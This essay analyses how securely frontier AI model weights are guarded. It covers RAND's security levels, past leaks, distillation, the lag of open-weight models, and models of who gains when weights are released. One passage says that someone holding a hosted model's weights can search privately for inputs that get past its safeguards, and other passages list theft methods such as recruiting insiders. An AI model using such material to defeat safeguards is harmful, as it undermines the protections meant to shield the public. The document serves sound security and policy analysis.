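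Weights are nonetheless easier to guard than ideas, which is partly why RAND chose to study them. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many staff need to know it. But few people need to read the whole weights file, even if they use the model every day. A later RAND report describes algorithmic insights as far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

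A defender who controls the connection can also make a terabyte slow to move. If the data centre's equipment limits unexplained outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, the file in the example takes about 93 days to transfer out instead of 2.2 hours. Brundage proposes limits of this kind, with hardware at both ends of each cable that lets through only approved types of data. These limits would be easier to enforce in an isolated research cluster than in a service that sends text to millions of customers.

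Experts disagree about how far this can work for a model in use. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights. By contrast, Nevo said, decades of trial and error have shown that cryptographic keys can sign messages 100 million times without leaking. Brundage uses the same comparison to argue for optimism, because the most valuable keys are in constant use and their owners routinely keep them safe. The comparison probably favours Nevo's view for now, because a key is tiny and can stay inside one specially built device, while a large model must be spread across many chips that use its weights for every answer. Brundage himself says that the hardware features meant to protect data during use didn't yet work for models of full commercial size.

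### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 report, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including information security staff from AI companies and national security officials. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then listed ways someone might obtain the weights. The list includes methods for which they found evidence of successful real-world use, some newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts said states had already used in secret.

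Besides hacking, a capable state could recruit employees, tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre, or study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside, according to AI Frontiers. It could try all of these methods at once for years and would need only one to work.

RAND then defined five security levels (SL). A system at a given level should probably stop the attackers listed beside that level in the table and those listed above them.

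| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, and untargeted attacks by more skilled groups |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations, with 1,000 people or more |

The levels are based on experts' estimates of how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, which RAND averaged. Most experts scored only a minority of the methods, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. Nobody has measured how often an SL3 system keeps out a criminal gang.

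### Leaks and thefts so far

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the file for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had given the file to outsiders and one of them passed it on, so nobody needed to break into a data centre.

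As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a hosted model's weights. Several incidents since then have sounded like thefts but involved something else. In one, unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos through an outside supplier's systems, according to a 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. Latta, a Republican congressman. The letter states that this was not weight theft. The intruders could use the model but did not have a copy of its weights.

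Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, also does not copy the other model's weights. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Anthropic had found three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies could use those answers to train similar models, but they still had to do the training.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked five leading American developers for everything they knew about attempts to obtain their weights, according to *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026) on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. The site describes theft of complete weights as still fairly rare but doesn't cite a case.

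### Security in the laboratories

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, rates the security of the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. On RAND's scale, SL3 security can disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders, but not the better-resourced attackers that worry Congress most.

In April 2026 US senators sent identical letters to nine companies, asking whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) and how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat. Defense One adds that the White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI, as it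 has for quantum research.

The highest security level, SL5, had no detailed standard until May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most serious state operations, which is a modest claim for the highest level.

Staffing makes SL5 harder to achieve than the Manhattan Project's security was. By some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, AI Frontiers reports, and government background checks can take years. Engineers who dislike the restrictions can also leave for a competitor. Nevo accepts that most staff would be unhappy with such extreme isolation, but says the SL5 rules would affect only the small groups who work directly on the most advanced models.

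Competition is a further obstacle. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 is appropriate for current models because the main danger is criminals stealing and publishing the weights. It accepts that real assurance would take SL5, but advises even a safety-minded company not to adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would be pressing it to move quickly. The argument is sound for a single company, but if every company follows it, none will be able to stop a determined state from stealing its weights.

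## Can weights be worked out by someone who has never seen them?

Locked server rooms and slow connections can keep a thief from taking a weight file, but they can't stop a rival from reaching the same result independently. Governments that guarded scientific secrets often had this problem, because a law of physics or a theorem is the same in every country, and people who investigate it carefully tend to reach the same answer. Weights differ because nobody can deduce the contents of a particular weight file, though this protects the developer only if a rival needs that particular file.

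### Secrets that other people found for themselves

In January 1978 Howard Morland, an American campaigner against nuclear weapons, asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anybody knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A student suggested that gamma rays from a fission bomb set off the fusion part. Morland (2005) says he then compared drawings in two encyclopedias and toured six of the seven factories that made components, on a $500 travel allowance from the magazine *The Progressive*. He also interviewed five prominent experts, but each either did not know the answer or did not want to help. In November a Manhattan Project veteran looked at one of the drawings and mentioned something it lacked. Morland worked out from this that a hydrogen bomb uses radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel.

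The US government went to court in March 1979 and blocked Morland's article for six months. It dropped the case after another amateur, Chuck Hansen, circulated his own speculations in an open letter. Morland got several things wrong, including the kind of radiation, and published a page of corrections a month after the article came out.

During the case, two physicists argued privately about whether the secret could have lasted, in letters that Morland (2002) published as *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore, thought it was bound to come out. Researchers who hoped to generate power by igniting tiny pellets of fusion fuel needed the same physics, a Soviet physicist had described it openly in 1976, and Japanese and German scientists already understood it. Hans Bethe, who supported the government, replied that France had excellent physicists and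 badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, yet took ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first thermonuclear test. (It was about eight and a half years, from 1960 to 1968.) He also doubted that a South African or an Argentine could have toured the factories as Morland did. Kidder was probably right that the principle would spread, but Bethe's example suggests it could take years to reach a country that wanted it.

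In public-key cryptography, the independent discoveries matched almost exactly. This technique lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved in 1970 that it was possible. Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* records that his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and that another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later found a different one. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method as Williamson in 1976, and three others described Cocks's method, now called RSA, in April 1977. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work.

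In both RSA and Cocks's version, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and reveals only their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number M and calculates

C = Mᵉ mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The recipient can recover M from C with the help of P and Q, but an eavesdropper would have to work out P and Q from N, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when the primes are large. The only real difference is that RSA lets the recipient choose the exponent e, whereas Cocks always used e = N.

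GCHQ did not discover everything the Americans did. Ellis says it had not anticipated another American scheme, based on a puzzle known as the knapsack problem. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says the British did not think of digital signatures. But secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of less than three and a half years on the method that became RSA.

### How often people find the same software flaw

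Researchers can measure rediscovery in software flaws, because many people examine the same programs. The rate matters to governments that keep flaws secret for spying, since criminals or other states may find the same flaws and use them first. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four widely used products. They found that 12.7% had been reported independently by at least two parties. The share ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, to 21.9% for Android, the phone operating system. A RAND study from the same year put the rediscovery rate at 5.76% a year, and at less than 1% within 90 days.

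These estimates differ partly because the researchers studied different flaws. CyberScoop reported that RAND had a private collection of more than 200 flaws that their holders had kept secret. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to developers. Flaws that skilled attackers choose to keep may be harder to find than average. Herr and colleagues also cite figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws. Duplicates made up 16.9% of its most severe category but 28.1% of the next one.

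The researchers also counted different events. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered when someone else found it and made it public. Herr and colleagues counted second reports that arrived before the developer published a repair. Few people report a flaw after that, so a developer that repairs flaws within a week seems to have less rediscovery than one that takes months. Poor records also lower the count. Two teams found the serious OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one of them, so the study's 12.7% doesn't include it as a rediscovery.

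Errors can also push the figure up. Herr and colleagues first reported 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. They lowered it after discovering that Google's own testing software had generated some of the duplicates for Chrome. Neither study measured how often a rival finds the same flaw and says nothing, which is what a government most wants to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figure.

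Both estimates also come from a time before people searched code with AI. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the core of the Linux operating system, said in 2026 that duplicate reports, which had never happened before, now arrived every day (quoted in Willison 2026). Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba had been reported more than once. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, blamed different people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. These are maintainers' impressions rather than careful counts, but they are what one would expect when more people search and their tools check the same places.

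### Why nobody can deduce a weight file

Morland could check his guesses against the behaviour of radiation, Cocks against the rules of arithmetic, and the bug hunters against a program's code, all of which already existed. A model's weights do not exist until someone trains the model, and they depend on choices and chance events that an outsider cannot reconstruct.

The final weights depend most obviously on the training data, including which web pages and books the developer collected, what it filtered out and which worked solutions it paid people to write. A good physicist can derive how radiation behaves, but nobody can deduce what was in a company's private collection of documents.

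A model's final weights also depend on chance. Training has to start from random numbers, because if all the units in a layer started with identical weights, they would receive identical corrections and never learn to do different things. Two runs on the same data with different random starts therefore finish with different weights. A developer who saves the random numbers can in principle repeat a run exactly, but this is difficult in practice because chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them slightly differently, and the small differences build up.

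Then there is the calculation. The correction at each step depends on the weights left by the step before, and nobody knows a way to skip to the end. The example model with 1 trillion weights took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A person doing one operation a second would need

9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁷ years

or about 20 million times the age of the universe. Guessing is no better. If each weight takes up one byte, it has 256 possible values, and the number of possible files has about 2.4 trillion digits. The only known way to work out the weights is to do the training.

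### Why a rival doesn't need the same file

A great many different files give the same ability, though. The simplest case is a tiny network with one input, x, and two units in the middle:

y = v₁ · f(w₁x) + v₂ · f(w₂x)

If the two units swap places, so that w₁ and v₁ trade values with w₂ and v₂, the file changes but y stays the same for every input. A layer with 4,096 units has 4,096! possible orders, a number with about 13,000 digits, and all of them produce identical outputs.

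Separately trained models differ by much more than the order of their units and answer many questions differently, but they can still be about equally useful. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, trained by competing companies, scored about the same on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. A customer who wants a project finished could reasonably use either, although similar scores on one test do not make the two models interchangeable.

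Being unable to deduce someone else's weights is hardly an obstacle for a rival company or state with enough chips, data and skilled staff, because any adequate set of weights will do and it can get one by training its own model. The restriction fails in much the same way as secrecy about public-key cryptography did, except that the second developer ends up with a different model of roughly the same capability instead of an exact match.

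The difference matters a great deal for everyone else. Morland needed $500 and about a year to reconstruct a principle that the government considered one of its most important secrets. No amateur could do the same with a leading model, because replacing its weights takes an industrial plant, as enriching uranium does.

The exact file matters even to a well-equipped rival in two situations. The first is an attack on the model itself. Someone who has a hosted model's weights can calculate which inputs are likely to get past its safeguards and test them privately. Another model's weights are a less reliable guide to those inputs.

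Investigators can also identify copied weights far more easily than copied ideas, provided they get to examine the file. When the government classified Keith Brueckner's ideas about fusion, he could argue that he had thought of them independently and perhaps first. A company caught with another's weights would find that hard to claim, because two training runs do not arrive at the same trillion numbers by chance.

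### The recipe behaves like an old-fashioned secret

To train a substitute, a rival needs chips, data and a recipe, which includes the layout of the network, the training method and the preparation of the data. The weights are the output of that training. Nobody can work them out by reasoning, but other people can think of the algorithmic insights that are the most valuable parts of the recipe.

These insights are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND. At that rate, a developer with the latest methods needs an eighth of the computing power that the same result took two years earlier. The researchers also point out that stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, whereas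 a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But an insight is useful only to someone who can afford to train models, or who can sell it to someone who can.

Someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques used to make them. The techniques are harder to keep secret than the weights, because they are scattered across files and people's heads and because some of the most important insights are very short. Participants in RAND's study thought that an idea like the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

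RAND consulted 20 experts for the study, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The researchers listed 44 ways to steal insights, most of them taken from RAND's earlier study of weights. Six are specific to insights, including coaxing information out of an employee in conversation, learning it from former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Experts judged several of the methods feasible even for amateurs, because these methods exploit careless habits such as leaving passwords exposed. The experts were most worried about spies who work through people.

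The study sets out five security levels for insights, aimed at the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. RAND illustrates this with a fictional researcher who prepares training data and wants to know how the training recipe responds to different data mixtures.

| Level | How the researcher learns about the recipe |
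|---|---|
| 1 | She can open the training team's files, as any employee can |
| 2 | The training team shares what she needs for her work |
| 3 | A colleague sends a summary without the actual techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer |
| 4 | Two people must approve the summary, and hidden marks in her copy would identify it if it leaked |
| 5 | She applies through an administrator without knowing who works on the recipe, and staff hand over the summary on a physical device |

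The fifth level also bans remote work on insights, restricts travel and provides for living quarters on site. RAND expects the conflict between security and productivity to be greater for insights than for weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and off employees' laptops, and RAND asks for this already at the second of its levels for weights. Researchers have to keep insights in their heads to do their jobs, and they often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly agreed that strict measures would improve security and be very costly, but they disagreed about whether the insights were worth it.

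The levels rest on the judgement of a small group, and nobody has tested them against a real intelligence service. They also can't stop a competitor from having the same idea. An insight keeps its special value until another party discovers it or something better replaces it, a period that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its shelf life. They expect this to last weeks for some insights and years for others. A developer may therefore spend heavily on guarding an insight that keeps its special value for only a few weeks.

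### The demonstration effect

Knowing that something works also gives rivals a reason to look for a way to do it, even if they know nothing about the method. In the 1960s Ellis and his colleagues assumed that secure communication without a shared secret was impossible, so they did not look for it. Ellis changed his mind when he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The scheme was impractical and Ellis did not use it, but it showed him that the recipient could take part in the encryption. He later proved in a few minutes that this could work for written messages too.

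Hiroshima was a far more public demonstration. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and within weeks Stalin had greatly expanded the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union also had the documents from Klaus Fuchs. The historian Alex Wellerstein told D'Agostino that Soviet scientists used these to check their own work and as a goal to reach, not as a blueprint. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the demonstration from that of the espionage. A demonstration alone was not enough for France, whose physicists knew by the mid-1950s that hydrogen bombs worked but not how to build one.

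A demonstration helps outsiders more when it reveals more about the method. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. The company hid the full chain from users but announced that it had used reinforcement learning and that results improved when the model had more time to think. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle improvement in training, however, may not be detectable from a model's behavior.

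The four months between the two releases do not measure the demonstration effect, because DeepSeek already had capable staff and a strong model to build on, and it may have been working on reasoning before o1 appeared. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also attribute part of DeepSeek's success to distillation, which uses another model's outputs rather than just the knowledge that the model works. Still, competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement which approach had succeeded, so they could spend their money on it and skip some of the failed experiments that make research so expensive.

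Keeping the weights secret does not prevent the demonstration effect, because every customer of a hosted model can see what is possible. A developer would have to hide the model's existence. GCHQ hid even the fact that public-key cryptography was possible, and Diffie and Hellman published the idea six years after Ellis proved it there.

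## If the weights stay secret, how long does the capability stay exclusive?

GCHQ sold nothing that could have revealed its encryption method, whereas AI developers sell access to their best models while keeping the weights secret. Anyone who can't get those weights can look for a substitute, meaning another model or method with roughly the same capability. Open-weight models are usually the easiest substitutes to obtain, so their lag behind the best hosted models roughly measures how long a capability stays exclusive.

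### How far behind the open-weight models are

Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model three months behind in general ability on 3 December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai make the Kimi and GLM models in the table.

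| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |
| Raschka, best American open-weight model | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 6 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
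| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because it puts releases from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared since. The lag is always shortest on release day, so release-day figures, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, understate how long people usually wait.

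The result also depends on the index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, on another Artificial Analysis index, the same Kimi model scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5. That index would give a shorter lag.

Epoch AI avoided the release-day problem in its own study of general ability by averaging the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. The average was four months, but the study counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average rose to six months.

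All these figures may understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* found them about four to six months behind on nine public sets of test questions and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may work harder to raise scores on public tests. A customer with an unusual task might therefore find the gap wider than Raschka's three months.

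Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a cybersecurity score of 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so the lag in October was six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag measured from release to release was only about four or five months. AISI measures lag this way, and its cybersecurity estimate nearly agrees with Epoch AI's when both are measured from release to release.

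AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at every difficulty level. It also ran longer tests, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these tests, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had few such networks and they had no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its earlier tests, on models released from January to September 2025, had shown a lag of six to ten months.

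Hacking ability does not always spread more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI's lag is longer for cybersecurity, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found the opposite for GLM-5.2. CAISI matched the model's general ability to that of a closed model from December 2025 and its cybersecurity ability to that of one from February 2026. A low cybersecurity score can also be deliberate. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

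Researchers can measure the gap between closed and open-weight models only for models that companies let them test. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that the leading companies may have stronger private models, which would make the true gap larger. For example, if a company finishes a model two months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appears three months after the release, the true gap is five months.

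Other leading companies catch up much sooner. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and share the top score on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came within three points of them in October. A capability may therefore stay exclusive to one company for weeks and to a few companies for months. People who want to run a model at home wait longest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the leading models within about a year.

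### Training a substitute

The first well-known attempt to withhold a language model's weights for safety reasons lasted less than nine months. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce misleading text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, posted a replica of the full model that they had made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI published its own full version in November, 264 days after the announcement (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

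Gokaslan and Cohen had never seen OpenAI's weights, but they had its published description of the method and collected web pages in a similar way. Their model had different weights but scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they tried.

The cost of matching GPT-2 has kept falling. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that the original training run cost about $43,000. He reproduced the model for $672 in 2024, and in early 2026 he spent about $73 to train a model that scored slightly higher on a group of tests, using eight chips for three hours. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for some of the drop, and better training data and methods account for the rest.

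GPT-2 is a poor guide to how soon amateurs could replace a leading model today, because it was cheap to train from the start and OpenAI had explained how it worked. If costs fell at the same rate, a training run that costs $700 million now, roughly the estimate given earlier for Grok 4, would cost $1 million in about seven years. People without much money get a substitute within months only because a well-funded company trains one and publishes the weights.

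That company benefits from better algorithms. The halving of computing needs every eight months that RAND cites works out at a factor of 2.8 a year. A comparison of two later models gives a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴, though DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on its index:

(2.1 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3.3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 6.4 times less computing in 21 months, or about 2.9 times less per year

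A more recent pair of models shows a much larger drop. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about an eleventh of the computing. However, Epoch AI labels its computing figure for GPT-5 speculative, and two models are too few to establish a rate. Some of the drop may reflect tuning to public tests or distillation rather than better algorithms.

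Small developers probably gain less from this progress than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested well-known improvements on small models. The researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in training efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the remainder came from techniques that help more as computing increases.

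A developer that already has a good model can also improve it without repeating pre-training. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". In those two months, GLM's cybersecurity capability rose from roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.6 to just below that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

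### Learning from a hosted model's answers

Distillation is another way to get a substitute, and selling access to a hosted model makes it possible. The developer of the new model, called the student, sends many requests to the hosted model, called the teacher, and records the answers. It then fine-tunes the student so that the same requests become more likely to produce the same answers. For a request x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, … , yₙ, training reduces

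L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, … , yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. L falls as the student gives those tokens higher probabilities. Someone who had the teacher's weights could also copy the probabilities it gave to every other possible token, which carry more information. Customers of a hosted model usually see only the text, and many providers hide part of the reasoning that led to it.

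Distillation is cheap compared with training. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused in early 2026 had more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, that is about 32 billion tokens. Willison's figures put the October 2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, so generating them would cost about $640,000. Those tokens are only about a thousandth of the 30 trillion used to train the example model described earlier, so a developer still needs a capable student model and uses the teacher's answers to improve particular skills, such as writing code.

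Developers dispute how much of the open-weight models' progress comes from distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of distillation by themselves, because the web contains so much text written by popular models that any developer who trains on web pages will include some of it.

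By October the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency had all taken action over distillation, and OpenAI had published its first report on countering it. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that Chinese developers then went more than two months without a major release, which many people took as proof that they depended on American models. Moonshot had already denied copying and attributed the gains in its Kimi K3 model to its own changes to the network's design. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro settles the matter in Moonshot's favour, because it improved after Anthropic had strengthened its defences.

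Kimi K3.1 Pro is good evidence against the claim that Chinese models get all their capability from distillation. It is much weaker evidence on whether distillation helped, because Moonshot could have used answers that it or others had collected earlier, and no defence blocks every account. Nobody outside these companies can yet say how much longer the lag would be without distillation. If it would be a lot longer, a developer shortens its own lead by selling access, however well it guards the weights.

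### Who has to wait

An average lag does not show who is waiting. Commey models this question with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can try to get substitutes by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or buying access through intermediaries. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and protect networks, often with little money. Opportunists would misuse a capability if it were easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble for it.

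Suppose a developer withholds a model. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long the group has been looking. The probability that the group has a substitute by time t is then

1 − e^(−λt)

If the developer publishes the weights instead, the probability rises to 1. Let q be how useful the capability is to the group. Release adds to the group's expected capability at time t

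q × [1 − (1 − e^(−λt))] = q · e^(−λt)

Commey uses rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, these give:

| Group | λ per year | Average wait | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50q |
| Opportunists with no substitute | 0 | No end | q |

If these numbers are right, withholding a model hurts defenders more than it hurts the adversaries it is meant to stop, because most of those adversaries would have found an alternative within the year. Withholding has its largest effect on opportunists.

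How much release adds for adversaries compared with defenders depends on the rate at which each group finds substitutes. Commey chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, so release adds 0.82q for adversaries and only 0.22q for defenders. Those rates might describe a well-guarded capability that friendly companies can license.

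The result also assumes that the capability is equally useful to adversaries and defenders. Commey's full model sets q at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which makes the gains after a year nearly equal, at 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. Because the defenders' advantage builds up over time, adversaries would gain more from release for about the first seven months, and defenders would gain more only after that. The conclusion therefore depends on whether one looks a few months or a year ahead.

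A less obvious assumption is that the groups find their substitutes independently. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, adversaries and defenders could download it on the same day. If most people get their substitute that way, the two rates are almost equal, and the groups differ in whether they can run and use the model. Moonshot advises using at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small hospital may wait far longer than a state agency to use a model that both can download.

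The measured lags also suggest that Commey's average waits of more than a year are overestimates for anyone with the hardware. If an adequate open-weight model always appeared after six months, releasing the secret weights would add nothing to anyone's capability at one year. Whether a model is adequate depends on the task. One that is six months behind may be good enough for writing fraudulent emails but not for breaking into a bank's computers.

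The assumption that adversaries find substitutes at a constant rate is also doubtful. In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries have nearly an 8% chance of finding a substitute in the first month. Independent training is very unlikely to succeed that soon when only one company has the capability and has just achieved it, though theft might. The monthly chance probably rises as methods spread and training gets cheaper.

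Even perfect estimates of the rates would not be enough to decide whether to release a model, because the good or harm a unit of capability does depends on who has it. Suppose q equals 1 for every group, and a unit does as much harm with an adversary or an opportunist as it does good with a defender. With the table's three figures, release then adds 0.50 of benefit and 1.39 of harm. If opportunists do only a tenth as much harm per unit as adversaries, the harm falls to 0.49, almost equal to the benefit. Commey adds a one-time penalty because nobody can recall released weights, which could make withholding the better choice again. Benefits unrelated to security, such as privacy and competition, favour release.

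Commey also ran a fuller version with 2,048 combinations of inputs, comparing four policies. Publishing the weights with default safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access and publishing later in 31.3%, keeping permanent control in 18.3%, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs and are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones.

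The amount of opportunistic misuse affected the case for permanent control more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries did. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. It was best in 25.3% of the combinations with the slowest adversaries and 12.9% of those with the fastest. People who argue that withholding is pointless because China will catch up are therefore focusing on the less important factor, at least in this model. The more important one is how many people would misuse a capability only if it were easy to get, which Commey lists among the quantities nobody has measured.

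### What a few months are worth

A delay can prevent harm even if nobody uses the time to prepare. If opportunists with a new model would cause $10 million of damage a month, keeping it from them for five months prevents about $50 million of damage, provided they don't make up for the lost time later. This argument is stronger for frequent, moderate harms such as fraud than for a rare catastrophe, which a delay may only postpone.

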